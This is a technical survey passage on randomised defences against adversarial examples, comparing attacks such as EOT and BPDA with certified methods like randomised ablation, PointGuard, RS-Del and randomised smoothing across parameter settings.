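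Clean accuracy was 65.4% with the defence, compared with about 76% for the same type of network without it. Under four attacks, the defended network classified between 41.1% and 49.5% of images correctly. The L2 norm of the perturbations averaged 6% of the image's L2 norm. Guo and colleagues' attacker knew the network but not the cropping, so this was an easier test for the defence than a white-box attack.

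The same paper introduces two other random defences, also with fixed parameters. One drops pixels with probability 0.5 and builds the smoothest image that fits the rest. The other, image quilting, rebuilds the image from a database of a million clean 5-by-5 patches, choosing each patch at random from the $K$ closest matches. Guo and colleagues used $K=1$ in their first experiments and $K=10$ later. At $K=1$ quilting always picks the closest match, so it isn't random, yet it withstood 80–90% of attacks by an attacker who didn't have the defended network. The tests at $K=10$ also changed other conditions, including the attacker's knowledge, so they don't isolate the effect of $K$. Guo and colleagues nevertheless concluded that randomness is particularly crucial for a strong defence.

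### Randomly dropping activations

Stochastic activation pruning (SAP), which Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, drops small activations more often than large ones. In a layer with activations $h_1,\dots,h_m$, it makes $r$ random draws with replacement, choosing activation $j$ each time with probability

$$p_j = \frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k |h_k|}.$$

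Activation $j$ survives if at least one of the $r$ draws picks it, which happens with probability $q_j = 1-(1-p_j)^r$. SAP sets the other activations to zero and divides each survivor by its $q_j$, so that each activation's average over many runs equals its original value.

Unlike a higher dropping rate, a higher $r$ drops fewer activations, because it means more draws. If all the activations in a large layer were the same size, $r=m/2$ would keep about 39% of them, $r=m$ about 63% and $r=2m$ about 86%. Real activations vary in size, so the actual shares differ from these. Dhillon and colleagues express $r$ as a percentage of $m$ and use 100% in most of their experiments.

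On a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, SAP at the 100% setting reduced clean accuracy from 89.8% to 83.3%. The same setting did much more harm to some programs that play Atari video games, reducing scores on unaltered input by between 4.5% and 65.8% across six games. A default that lowers accuracy by 6.5 points on one task can therefore be a poor choice for another.

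Of the three papers, only the SAP paper varies its main parameter, the number of draws. With many draws, SAP behaved like the original network, and with few, it lost accuracy on clean inputs. But the sweep used a single-step attack, with the gradient averaged over the defence's randomness, which is too weak to show which settings are robust.

Dhillon and colleagues also tried an attack with several steps. With a budget of four brightness levels, it took only four steps, each averaging 10 draws. SAP kept 76.7% accuracy when they computed the attack on the defended network, but 50.8% when they computed it on the undefended one. The attack worked better when it ignored the defence, which suggests that SAP was mostly making the gradients less useful to the attacker. Dhillon and colleagues gave a similar explanation, that attacks on SAP are noisier and take more computation.

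### The 2018 attacks and a correction

Athalye and colleagues attacked all three defences in their 2018 study of obfuscated gradients. Against resizing and padding, they used EOT with a budget of about 8/255, which reduced accuracy to 0.0%. The network gave every adversarial example the label the attacker had chosen. They counted an example as successful only if the network misclassified it on all 10 random draws, so lucky draws can't explain the result.

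EOT also broke random cropping. Quilting and the pixel-dropping defence contain operations with no usable gradient, so Athalye and colleagues added Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) for those two. The attacker runs the real defence to get a prediction, but computes the gradient as if a simpler operation had replaced the defence. Even the strongest defence in Guo and colleagues' paper fell to 0% accuracy at the smallest budget that paper considers. Athalye and colleagues' attacker knew about the transformation, unlike the one Guo and colleagues had tested against.

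For SAP, Athalye and colleagues averaged 10 draws per step and reported 0% accuracy at a budget of 0.031. They found similar robustness at the other dropping rates they tried, which suggests that SAP failed regardless of the rate.

Two years later, however, *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020) reported that the 2018 test had used a weakened version of SAP. The original defence averages its output over many runs, but the tested version used one run per prediction. A single run at the recommended $r=m$ is less accurate, so Carlini, who wrote the tested version, had to set $r=2m$ to keep clean accuracy near 83%. As a result, the tested version dropped fewer activations than the original defence.

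The two parameters therefore interact. Averaging over more runs lets an operator drop more activations at the same clean accuracy, and a sweep of $r$ with a single run per prediction would miss this. Dhillon and Carlini say that the need for a different value of $r$ should itself have revealed the error.

With $r=m$ and predictions averaged over 100 runs, the 2018 attack produced the attacker's chosen label less than 50% of the time, even after more than 10,000 steps. Adversarial examples made on the undefended network succeeded 70% of the time. Dhillon and Carlini then reduced accuracy to 0.1% using BPDA, which ran the real defence forwards but computed gradients as if it dropped no activations.

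So the correct setting made one attack fail but left the network just as easy to fool with another. Someone who tested a range of $r$ values using only the 2018 attack could have seen accuracy under attack rise sharply between $r=2m$ and $r=m$, and concluded that the dropping rate was very important for security.

### The same defences without EOT

The 2018 attacks gave the impression that an attacker needs EOT to defeat random defences. Gao and colleagues tested this by running the official attack code with one random draw per step. In the table below, success means any wrong label, and compute is the number of gradient computations (steps times draws per step).

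| Defence | Attack | Steps | Draws per step | Step size | Cost | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo | with EOT | 1,000 | 30 | 0.1 | 30,000 | 100% |
| Guo | without EOT | 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Xie | with EOT | 1,000 | 30 | 0.1 | 30,000 | 100% |
| Xie | without EOT | 200 | 1 | 0.1 | 200 | 100% |
| Dhillon | with EOT | 500 | 10 | 0.1 | 5,000 | 100% |
| Dhillon | without EOT | 500 | 1 | 0.1 | 500 | 100% |

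Gao and colleagues write that EOT is unnecessary if the attack runs for more steps with a smaller step size. That claim fits two later defences in their study better than these three. None of the attacks on these three needed more steps, and the attack on Xie and colleagues' defence took only a fifth as many. The step size changed only in the attack on Guo and colleagues' defence, where it was a hundred times smaller. The result for SAP is less certain, because the official code may still have contained the error from 2018, in which case the 100% applies to the weakened version.

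A single-draw attack can work because an adversarial example is the sum of many steps. Take one pixel and let $s_i$ be the sign of its gradient at step $i$, which depends on that step's random draw. Ignoring the budget, after $K$ steps of size $\alpha$ the pixel has moved by

$$\alpha\,(s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_K).$$

Steps in the wrong direction partly cancel steps in the right one, so the sum of the steps follows the direction given by most of the defence's random draws. If the image changes little between steps, this sum is roughly $K\alpha$ times the average sign over those draws.

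The step size matters because the budget limits how far each pixel can move from its original value. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the loss on 60% of draws and lowers it on the other 40%, and that the budget is 8/255. With steps of 1/255, the pixel can take 17 values, from eight levels darker to eight levels brighter. In the long run each value is 1.5 times as likely as the one below it, because 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the pixel is brighter than it started about 96% of the time. With steps of 16/255, one step crosses the whole range, so the pixel's value depends only on the latest draw and it is brighter just 60% of the time. With small steps, the image reflects many earlier draws, which may be why a smaller step size worked against Guo and colleagues' defence.

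Averaging over steps is unreliable when the draws are almost evenly split. If 51% of draws give a gradient that brightens a pixel, the pixel ends up brighter than it started only about 56% of the time, even with the small steps. EOT and plain PGD can also move a pixel in opposite directions. Suppose 60% of draws give a pixel a gradient of 1 and 40% give it a gradient of −3. EOT averages these to −0.6 and darkens the pixel, whereas plain PGD uses only the sign of each draw's gradient and tends to brighten it.

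Averaging across steps probably also explains the result of the rotation test by Gao and colleagues described earlier, in which 50 single-draw steps did exactly as well as 10 steps with five draws each. The attacks had a step size of 1/255 or 2/255, small enough for averaging across steps to work. Both attacks succeeded almost every time, so the test shows that EOT was unnecessary here, but not whether the two attacks are equally efficient.

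### Whether stronger settings would have helped

None of these studies varies the resizing range or the crop size under a strong attack, so they don't directly show how either setting affects its defence. A wider resizing range seems unlikely to have stopped the attack. Rotating an image by up to 90 degrees changes it far more than enlarging it by 10%, yet an attacker needed only 50 gradient computations to defeat random rotation. A wider resizing range might well raise the number of gradient computations needed, but that number starts at only 200, and white-box attackers can run thousands.

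Each random crop already leaves out 84% of the image, and cropping lowers clean accuracy by about 11 points. Resizing and padding makes the network misclassify at most 2.7% of the images it initially classified correctly. The attack without EOT succeeded 99.0% of the time against Guo and colleagues' defence and 100% against Xie and colleagues'. The two tests used different budgets and measured them differently, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it gives no sign that the larger loss of accuracy brought much extra protection. Smaller crops would leave the network even less of the image to classify.

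The evidence for SAP is better. The corrected version dropped more activations than the one attacked in 2018 and still kept only 0.1% accuracy under the BPDA attack. Dropping even more activations would reduce clean accuracy further, and the extra randomness wouldn't affect gradients that an attacker computes on the undefended network. The attack could fail if the defended network behaved very differently from the undefended one, but the defended network would then probably misclassify many clean images too.

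Dhillon and colleagues also tested several other kinds of randomness inside the network at a range of levels, again with a one-step attack. Adding Gaussian noise to the weights gave no significant improvement at any level, and accuracy on perturbed images fell as the noise increased. Adding noise to the activations didn't help either.

Training the network on the random changes can recover clean accuracy, but it can also weaken the defence. A possible example comes from Xie and colleagues, who tested random changes of brightness, saturation, hue and contrast, using the same ranges as the networks had seen in training. Clean accuracy stayed above 99%. But when the attacker ignored the defence and ran C&W on Inception V3, accuracy was only 34.5% with random brightness, compared with 96.9% with resizing and padding. Training may not fully explain the difference, since changing the brightness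 also leaves every part of the perturbation in the same position.

### Dropout during training and during prediction

Ordinary dropout sets each activation to zero with the same probability, whatever its size. Its usual purpose is to prevent overfitting, which requires dropout only during training. If it stays on during prediction, the output varies from run to run and the attacker faces a randomised defence. If it is turned off after training, the network is deterministic, and the dropout rate can affect robustness only through the trained weights.

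*Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) describes defensive dropout, which drops activations during both training and testing, possibly at different rates. An evaluation that reports only "dropout 0.5" therefore leaves unclear whether that rate applies to training, testing or both.

Dhillon and colleagues compared three arrangements on CIFAR-10, each at several dropout rates. When they added dropout only during prediction, low rates made little difference under small perturbations, and accuracy fell very quickly under larger ones. Networks trained with dropout were no more robust than the original, whether or not dropout stayed on during prediction. Dhillon and colleagues suspect that training with dropout makes a network give similar outputs whichever activations are missing. If so, leaving dropout on during prediction does little more to hinder an attacker.

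In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) studied training with dropout for network intrusion detection, where a classifier labels traffic as harmless or malicious. They tested five neural networks, with one to five hidden layers, against three gradient attacks, including PGD, and compared training with a dropout rate of 0.5 to training without dropout. Their attack success rate is the share of adversarial examples that change a correct prediction to an incorrect one.

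Dropout made only a marginal difference. The attack success rate was slightly lower with dropout in some cases, such as the network with five hidden layers, but the 95% confidence intervals overlapped heavily. This overlap doesn't rule out a small effect, particularly if the intervals include the variation between different budgets and sets of input features, as those elsewhere in the paper do. The study tested only one non-zero dropout rate, so it can't show whether 0.2 or 0.8 would have done better. In the same experiments, the number of layers and the choice of activation function (the formula each unit applies to its input) affected attack success much more clearly than dropout did.

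## Random sampling of pixels, points and bytes

A small random sample of an input will often leave out the few pixels, points or bytes that an attacker has altered. If a classifier takes a vote over many such samples, most of the votes will match those on the original input, and a counting argument limits how many votes the attacker can change. The result is a certificate, a proof that no change within a given size alters the prediction. Certified results don't depend on the strength of any attack, so researchers can compare them across settings without re-tuning an attack for each one.

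### The chance of sampling an altered pixel

*Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) describes a defence that keeps $k$ of an image's $d$ pixels at random and blanks out the rest. A network labels many such samples, and the defence returns the most common label. The attacker may change any $r$ pixels by any amount, but no others.

There are $\binom{d}{k}$ possible samples, all equally likely, and $\binom{d-r}{k}$ of them contain no altered pixel. The chance that a sample includes at least one altered pixel is therefore

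$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{d-r}{k}}{\binom{d}{k}}.$$

When a sample misses every altered pixel, the network receives exactly what it would have received from the original image, so it gives the same label. The attacker can change the label only on the remaining samples, which make up a share $\Delta$ of the total. Let $p$ be the probability that a sample of the original image gets the winning label. The attack can't push this below $p - \Delta$, so if

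$$p > \tfrac{1}{2} + \Delta,$$

the label keeps its majority whatever the attacker does to the $r$ pixels.

MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has images of 784 pixels. Suppose the attacker alters eight of them and the defence keeps 45. The first altered pixel is among the discarded ones with probability 739/784, the next with probability 738/783, and so on, which gives

$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{739}{784}\cdot\frac{738}{783}\cdots\frac{732}{777} \approx 0.38.$$

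Any image with $p$ above 0.88 is therefore certified against eight altered pixels. If the defence keeps 150 pixels, $\Delta$ is about 0.82 and $p$ would have to exceed 1.32, which is impossible, so this test can't certify any image against eight altered pixels. The test fails once the defence keeps 65 pixels, because $\Delta$ then exceeds one half.

Keeping fewer pixels always lowers $\Delta$. With only five, the formula would allow a certificate against 101 altered pixels if $p$ were close to 1, but $p$ is far too low because the network can't reliably recognise a digit from five pixels.

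### How many pixels to keep

Levine and Feizi trained a separate network for each value of $k$, on samples of that size. They used 10,000 samples per image to compute a lower bound on $p$ that holds with 95% confidence. The MNIST results below include the median certificate over all test images, counting misclassified images as having none. The last row gives the largest certificate that the formula allows at each $k$, even for a network that is always right.

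| Pixels kept | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 32.3 | 74.9 | 86.1 | 90.3 | 94.7 | 96.7 | 97.8 | 98.4 | 98.8 |
| Median certificate (pixels) | none | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Largest possible (pixels) | 101 | 52 | 35 | 26 | 17 | 11 | 8 | 6 | 5 |

Certificates are small at low $k$ because the network recognises images poorly, and at high $k$ because of the certificate formula. The median certificate hardly changes between 30 and 60 retained pixels, so an operator who misses the best value by a third loses at most one pixel from it. Larger errors do more harm when $k$ is too low than when it is too high. Keeping 10 pixels reduces the median to zero and lowers clean accuracy by 22 points, while keeping 100 halves the median and slightly improves clean accuracy.

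The sweeps on colour photographs have a similar shape:

| Dataset | Pixels kept | Share kept | Clean accuracy | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 2.4% | 68.4% | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 4.9% | 74.2% | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 | 7.3% | 78.3% | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 9.8% | 80.9% | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 | 14.6% | 85.2% | 4 |
| ImageNet | 500 | 1.0% | 52.8% | 0 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 2.0% | 61.0% | 16 |
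| ImageNet | 2,000 | 4.0% | 62.5% | 11 |

The defence reduces accuracy much more on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet than on MNIST. An undefended network of the same type gets 93.0% on CIFAR-10 and about 76% on ImageNet. The best share of pixels to keep differs between datasets, so an operator can't reuse one dataset's value for another.

On ImageNet, the best setting depends on which images the median includes. Over all images, the median is largest when $k=1{,}000$ pixels are retained. Over only the images that the defence classifies correctly, the median is 63 pixels at $k=500$, 33 at $k=1{,}000$ and 16 at $k=2{,}000$. The smallest sample looks best on this second measure, but the measure excludes the almost half of images that the defence misclassifies at $k=500$. The test used only 400 images, and three settings are too few to locate the best value of $k$.

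A certificate is a lower bound, so an attacker may need to change more pixels than it covers. Levine and Feizi tested this on 275 MNIST digits at $k=45$, using a query-based attack that tries to minimise the number of pixels changed. The attack had to change a median of 31 pixels, compared with the certified 8 and with 9 for an undefended network. A better attack might need fewer. They attacked only one setting, so we don't know whether resistance to actual attacks also peaks near $k=45$.

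How the defence marks dropped pixels also matters. Levine and Feizi gave them a code that no real colour shares. Using the average colour instead reduced the median MNIST certificate only from 8 to 7. A competing method replaces dropped pixels with random colours, so the input doesn't show which pixels are real. Its median certificate was 4.

### Random points against outlier removal

A point cloud describes an object as a set of points on its surface, as a laser scanner would record it. The simplest random defence discards some of the points and classifies the rest once, with no vote. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *DUP-Net*, call this simple random sampling and compare it with statistical outlier removal, which is not random. Outlier removal computes each point's average distance $d_i$ to its nearest neighbours and keeps the point only if

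$$d_i < \bar{d} + c\,\sigma,$$

where $\bar{d}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of these distances over the whole cloud. The number of neighbours and the threshold $c$ are its parameters.

The tests used PointNet, a classifier for point clouds, on ModelNet40, a collection of computer-designed objects in 40 categories. Each cloud had 1,024 points. Random sampling dropped 500 of them, and outlier removal used two neighbours and $c=1.1$. Accuracy was as follows:

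| Attack | No defence | Random sampling | Outlier removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3% | 83.0% | 86.5% |
| Shifting points | 0.7% | 64.7% | 81.4% |
| Adding points | 12.7% | 58.8% | 59.8% |
| Deleting 200 points | 39.1% | 35.1% | 36.8% |

As Zhou and colleagues increased the number of points that random sampling drops, clean accuracy fell steadily. Accuracy under the shifting attack rose to 65.1% and then declined as the object lost its shape. For outlier removal, they varied the number of neighbours but held $c$ at 1.1. The defence does nothing with zero neighbours and works with one or more. Even at its best number of dropped points, random sampling stayed about 16 percentage points below outlier removal.

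That sweep doesn't show what a bad threshold does. If $c$ is very high, outlier removal keeps every point and gives no protection. At $c=0$ it discards every point with above-average spacing, which probably includes real parts of the object where the scan is sparse. Random sampling has no such threshold, and an operator knows exactly how many points it will remove, but its result is worse than that of outlier removal at a good setting.

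The choice of attack can also reverse the ranking. *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* (2019) states that outlier removal assumes any outlier comes from the attack. The defence also needs the attack to produce outliers, which an attacker can avoid by adding a dense cluster, where each new point has close neighbours. Against three added clusters, random sampling kept 92.0% accuracy and DUP-Net, which combines outlier removal with a network that adds points back, kept 87.6%. Against three small added objects, the figures were 92.4% and 68.4%. *Adversarial Shape Perturbations on 3D Point Clouds* (Liu, Yu and Su, 2019) describes attacks that bend the surface or grow thin sticks from it, so that the altered cloud is one connected object. Some of these attacks remained effective against defences that remove points.

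Both defences lowered accuracy further when the attacker deleted points, because they deleted still more. They could also lower accuracy when the attack was made for a different network. Point clouds with points shifted to fool PointNet barely affected DGCNN, which classified 91.2% of them correctly without a defence. Its accuracy fell to 68.2% with random sampling and 40.7% with DUP-Net.

All of these attackers were unaware of the defence. However, Zhou and colleagues also tested a white-box attack on a network that randomly dropped points at a rate of 0.5 before its final pooling step. The attack, which shifted points, reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. They concluded that built-in dropping is a poor imitation of their removal step. Another explanation is that random dropping offers little protection once an attacker can compute gradients through it, though they don't say whether the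 dropping stayed on during prediction. Outlier removal has no usable gradient, which Zhou and colleagues considered an advantage. Liu, Jia and Gong (2021) report in *PointGuard* that a 2020 attack nevertheless achieved high success rates against DUP-Net.

Newer studies still drop 500 points. In *Generating Adversarial Point Clouds Using Diffusion Model* (2025), this greatly reduced the success of older attacks but not of the paper's own attack, which uses a generative model. *Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform* (2025) also tests random sampling at the same setting. *APC* (2026) lists random sampling and outlier removal as the simplest defences of their type. No recent study seems to have swept either defence's parameters against an attacker who adapts to each setting, so the 2018 curves remain weak evidence about security.

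### Voting over small point samples

At its usual setting, simple random sampling keeps 524 of 1,024 points, so a single altered point appears in 51% of samples. $\Delta$ is then already above one half, so adding voting wouldn't give a certificate. Liu, Jia and Gong's PointGuard defence keeps only 16 of 2,048 points and votes over 10,000 samples.

It compares the winning label with the runner-up, because with 40 classes a label can win with less than half of the votes. If the attacker modifies points, every affected sample could move a vote from the winner to the runner-up, so the winner's lead must exceed $2\Delta$. If the attacker only deletes points, the winner can lose votes but the runner-up gains no new samples, so a lead of $\Delta$ is enough. With 30 changed points and $k=16$, the winner needs a lead of about 42 percentage points against modification, 26 against addition and 21 against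 deletion, so the same $k$ protects least against modification and most against deletion.

On ModelNet40, PointGuard had a certified accuracy of 69.7% against an attacker who can modify any 30 points, which is the share of test clouds it classified correctly with a proof that no such attack could change the answer. An actual attack of that size reduced an undefended PointNet's accuracy to 0%. Smaller samples lowered accuracy on unaltered clouds but made certified accuracy fall more slowly as the number of altered points grew, the same trade-off as in images.

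Liu, Jia and Gong also compare their certificates with DUP-Net's measured accuracy when an attacker deletes 50, 100 or 150 points. They report 76.1%, 67.7% and 57.7% for DUP-Net, but in the table by Zhou and colleagues these figures are for the network that adds points alone. The full DUP-Net scored 73.9%, 64.3% and 54.4%, and PointGuard certified 73.4%, 64.3% and 53.5%. PointGuard's certified accuracy was therefore close to DUP-Net's measured accuracy against one particular attack. The comparison may favour PointGuard, whose clouds normally have twice as many points.

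The small sample still lowers accuracy. When *EPiC* (2023) retrained PointGuard with a different network, 16-point samples gave 80.5% accuracy. *EPiC* judges this trade-off significantly worse for overall accuracy than its own method, which also votes over partial clouds but lacks PointGuard's proof of robustness.

### Deleting bytes from malware

An attacker can insert bytes into a program file as well as overwrite them. An insertion shifts every byte after it, so a certificate based on comparing files position by position doesn't cover it. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) instead deletes each byte independently with probability $p_{\mathrm{del}}$, closes up the gaps, and takes a vote over a malware detector's classifications of many shortened copies.

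Suppose the attacker overwrites $r$ bytes. A copy loses all of them with probability $p_{\mathrm{del}}^r$, and what remains could equally have come from the original file. The chance that at least one altered byte survives is $1-p_{\mathrm{del}}^r$, which plays the part of $\Delta$. With two classes and an ordinary majority vote, the certificate covers up to

$$r^* = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-p)}{\log p_{\mathrm{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

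edits, where $p$ is again the winning label's share of the vote. Huang and colleagues prove that the formula holds for any mixture of insertions, deletions and substitutions, even though the defence itself only deletes.

They tested a range of deletion rates on Sleipnir2, a collection of Windows programs on which the undefended detector is 98.9% accurate. The last column shows the formula's result if every vote agrees.

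| Bytes deleted | Clean accuracy | Median certificate (bytes) | Largest possible (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 95% | 97.8% | 13 | 13 |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 22 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

The median certificate is at or just below the maximum at every setting, so the votes must have been almost unanimous for at least half of the files. Raising the deletion rate up to 99.5% enlarges the certificate and reduces accuracy very little. At 99.9%, the detector receives about 250 bytes of a 250,000-byte file, and accuracy drops sharply.

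The median certificate doesn't reveal this drop, because it stays high as long as the detector is confidently right on more than half of the files. The same problem appears on VTFeed, a second collection of programs. Deletion rates of 97% and 99% gave certificates of 22 and 68 bytes, as on Sleipnir2, but clean accuracy was 92.1% and 86.9%. Deleting 99% of the bytes lowers accuracy by 0.8 points on Sleipnir2 and by 12 on VTFeed. An operator who chose the rate by certificate size alone would miss this difference.

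The certificate also depends on the vote threshold, the share of copies that must look malicious before the detector flags a file. Attackers want malware to pass as harmless and have little reason to make harmless files look malicious, so the threshold can be set below half. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, lowering it raised the median certificate for malware to as much as 582 bytes with the same accuracy. By the formula, that requires a threshold of about 5%, which would leave harmless files with a certificate of about 11 bytes.

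One deletion rate may suit some inputs better than others. A rate of 99% leaves 10,000 bytes of a million-byte file but only 10 of a thousand-byte one. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) make the rate for text classifiers depend on the input's length. The proof then has to allow for an attacker who changes the rate by adding or removing words. They report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude, with little or no loss of clean accuracy. For a text of 200 words with 30,000 possible words for each position, an increase of 30 orders of magnitude could mean about five more edits, because each additional permitted substitution multiplies the number of texts by roughly a million.

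### Mistakes that weaken the proof

The derivation of $\Delta$ doesn't depend on how good the network is. A badly trained network or a poor encoding of missing pixels leads to small certificates and wrong answers, but it doesn't make a certificate false. Liu, Jia and Gong found that training on small samples greatly improved certified accuracy, because a network trained on whole point clouds does poorly on 16 points.

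Using too few votes shrinks the certificate but does not make the underlying classifier easier to attack. For an MNIST digit at $k=45$ on which every vote agrees, ten votes give a 95% confidence lower bound of only 0.74 on $p$, which is enough to certify four altered pixels. With 10,000 votes the label is the same, but the bound rises to 0.9997 and the certificate covers 11 pixels. PointGuard's certified accuracy also rose with the number of votes, then levelled off.

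Lowering the confidence level makes the reported certificates larger, but more of them may be false. The certificates grow little if there are plenty of votes. When Levine and Feizi raised the confidence from 95% to 99.9% and used 100,000 samples, their median certificates on MNIST and ImageNet did not change.

The most serious mistake is to rely on a certificate against a kind of attack it doesn't cover. If an attacker can change every pixel by up to 8/255, every sample can contain an altered pixel, so $\Delta$ equals one for any $k$. The same is true of an attack that slightly shifts every point in a cloud. The defence may still resist such attacks, but only testing can show this, and tuning the attack to each setting is difficult.

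Real malware attacks can also exceed the certified size. Huang, Marchant and colleagues ran six published attacks with no limit on the number of edits, after adapting the gradient-based ones to random deletion. Four of the six made far more changes than the certificates cover. An attack counted as successful if it made the detector pass a malicious file in any of five repeats. Random deletion gave the lowest success rate for four of the six attacks, and it cut the success rate of one attack that had no known defence by 20 percentage points. The proof doesn't explain these results, so a stronger attack could overturn them without contradicting any certificate.

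## Gaussian noise and the choice of noise level

Unlike random sampling, Gaussian noise can give a certificate against an attacker who changes every pixel slightly. The defence adds a random amount, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, to each channel value of each pixel. Its main parameter is the standard deviation $\sigma$, the typical size of those amounts when channel values run from 0 to 1. At $\sigma = 0.25$, a typical change is about 64 on a 0-to-255 scale.

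### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing is the vote over noisy copies of an image from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the winning label. If $p_A$ is above one half, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can change the defence's answer. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With a norm of 1, an attacker could change a single value by all 255 levels or 1,000 values by about 8 levels each. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)$ is 0, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.33.

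The proof considers what happens when the attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$. The noisy copies then follow the same bell curve, moved by a distance $\|\delta\|$. Of all the classifiers that give the winning label with probability $p_A$ before the move, the one that suffers most has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. For that classifier, the probability falls to

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right),$$

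which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|$ is less than $R$. Every other classifier loses less, so the guarantee holds for any network, however badly someone trained it. No larger radius is possible for someone who knows only $p_A$.

More noise helps because it makes the attacker's move smaller relative to the width of the bell curve. But it also hides the image from the network, which lowers $p_A$. These invented values show both effects:

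| $\sigma$ | $p_A$ | $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.99 | 2.33 | 0.58 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Doubling the noise level increases the certified radius only if $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ stays above half its previous value. It does when the noise level rises from 0.25 to 0.50, but not when it rises from 0.50 to 1.00.

### Accuracy and radius at each noise level

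The experiments in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* used a separate network for each noise level, trained on images with that much noise, and 100,000 noisy copies of each test image. At radius zero, certified accuracy is simply accuracy on unaltered images. These are the certified accuracies for ImageNet, in percent:

| $\sigma$ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
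|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 15 | 12 |

And these are the percentages for CIFAR-10:

| $\sigma$ | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 14 | 8 |
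| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 17 | 14 |

The paper's summary table lists $\sigma = 0.50$ as the best noise level for radius 2.0 on ImageNet, which must be an error. In the detailed results, the 19% certified accuracy at that radius comes from $\sigma = 1.00$, and $\sigma = 0.50$ certifies nothing.

The sudden zeros occur because the number of noisy copies limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on $p_A$ at the paper's 99.9% confidence level is only 0.99993, so the radius can't exceed $3.81\sigma$. That cap is 0.95 at $\sigma = 0.25$ and 1.91 at $\sigma = 0.50$. With 1,000 copies it would be $2.46\sigma$, so a hundredfold increase in computation raises the cap by only about half.

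Too little noise therefore reduces certified accuracy more than too much. At a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, noise levels of 0.25 and 0.50 give almost the same certified accuracy (42% and 43%), and 1.00 still gives 34%, but 0.12 gives 0%. The zero at 0.12 comes only from the limit on the number of copies. The operator would need about 450,000 copies of an image to certify it, even if every copy received the same label.

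Accuracy on unaltered images falls from 77% at $\sigma = 0.25$ to 47% at $\sigma = 1.00$, although certified accuracy at radius 0.5 alone would suggest that the noise level matters little above 0.25. The ImageNet figures come from only 500 images, so percentages near 50 have a margin of error of about 4 points either way.

The best noise level also depends on the size of the image. Averaging each two-by-two block of pixels halves the standard deviation of the noise and leaves a smaller version of the same picture. A classifier that averages the pixels this way first can therefore tolerate twice the noise on an image with twice the height and width, make the same prediction as on the small version, and certify a radius twice as large. A level tuned on small images is probably too low for large ones.

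The number of copies matters much less for predictions without a certificate. On ImageNet at $\sigma = 0.25$, the defence classified 65% of images correctly with 100 copies and 69% with 10,000, while abstentions fell from 12% to 1% of images. Most of the abstentions with 100 copies were on images that the defence would have misclassified. A prediction with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, compared with 110 seconds for a certificate. An operator who has already fixed $\sigma$ can therefore save a lot of computation with a small loss of accuracy.

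### A noise level for each image

A single noise level is a compromise between images, because the network may recognise one photograph through heavy noise and misclassify another under mild noise. Using a separate level $\sigma(x)$ for each image $x$ requires a proof that allows for an attacker changing $\sigma$ by changing the image. The proof above assumes that the original and the altered image get the same amount of noise.

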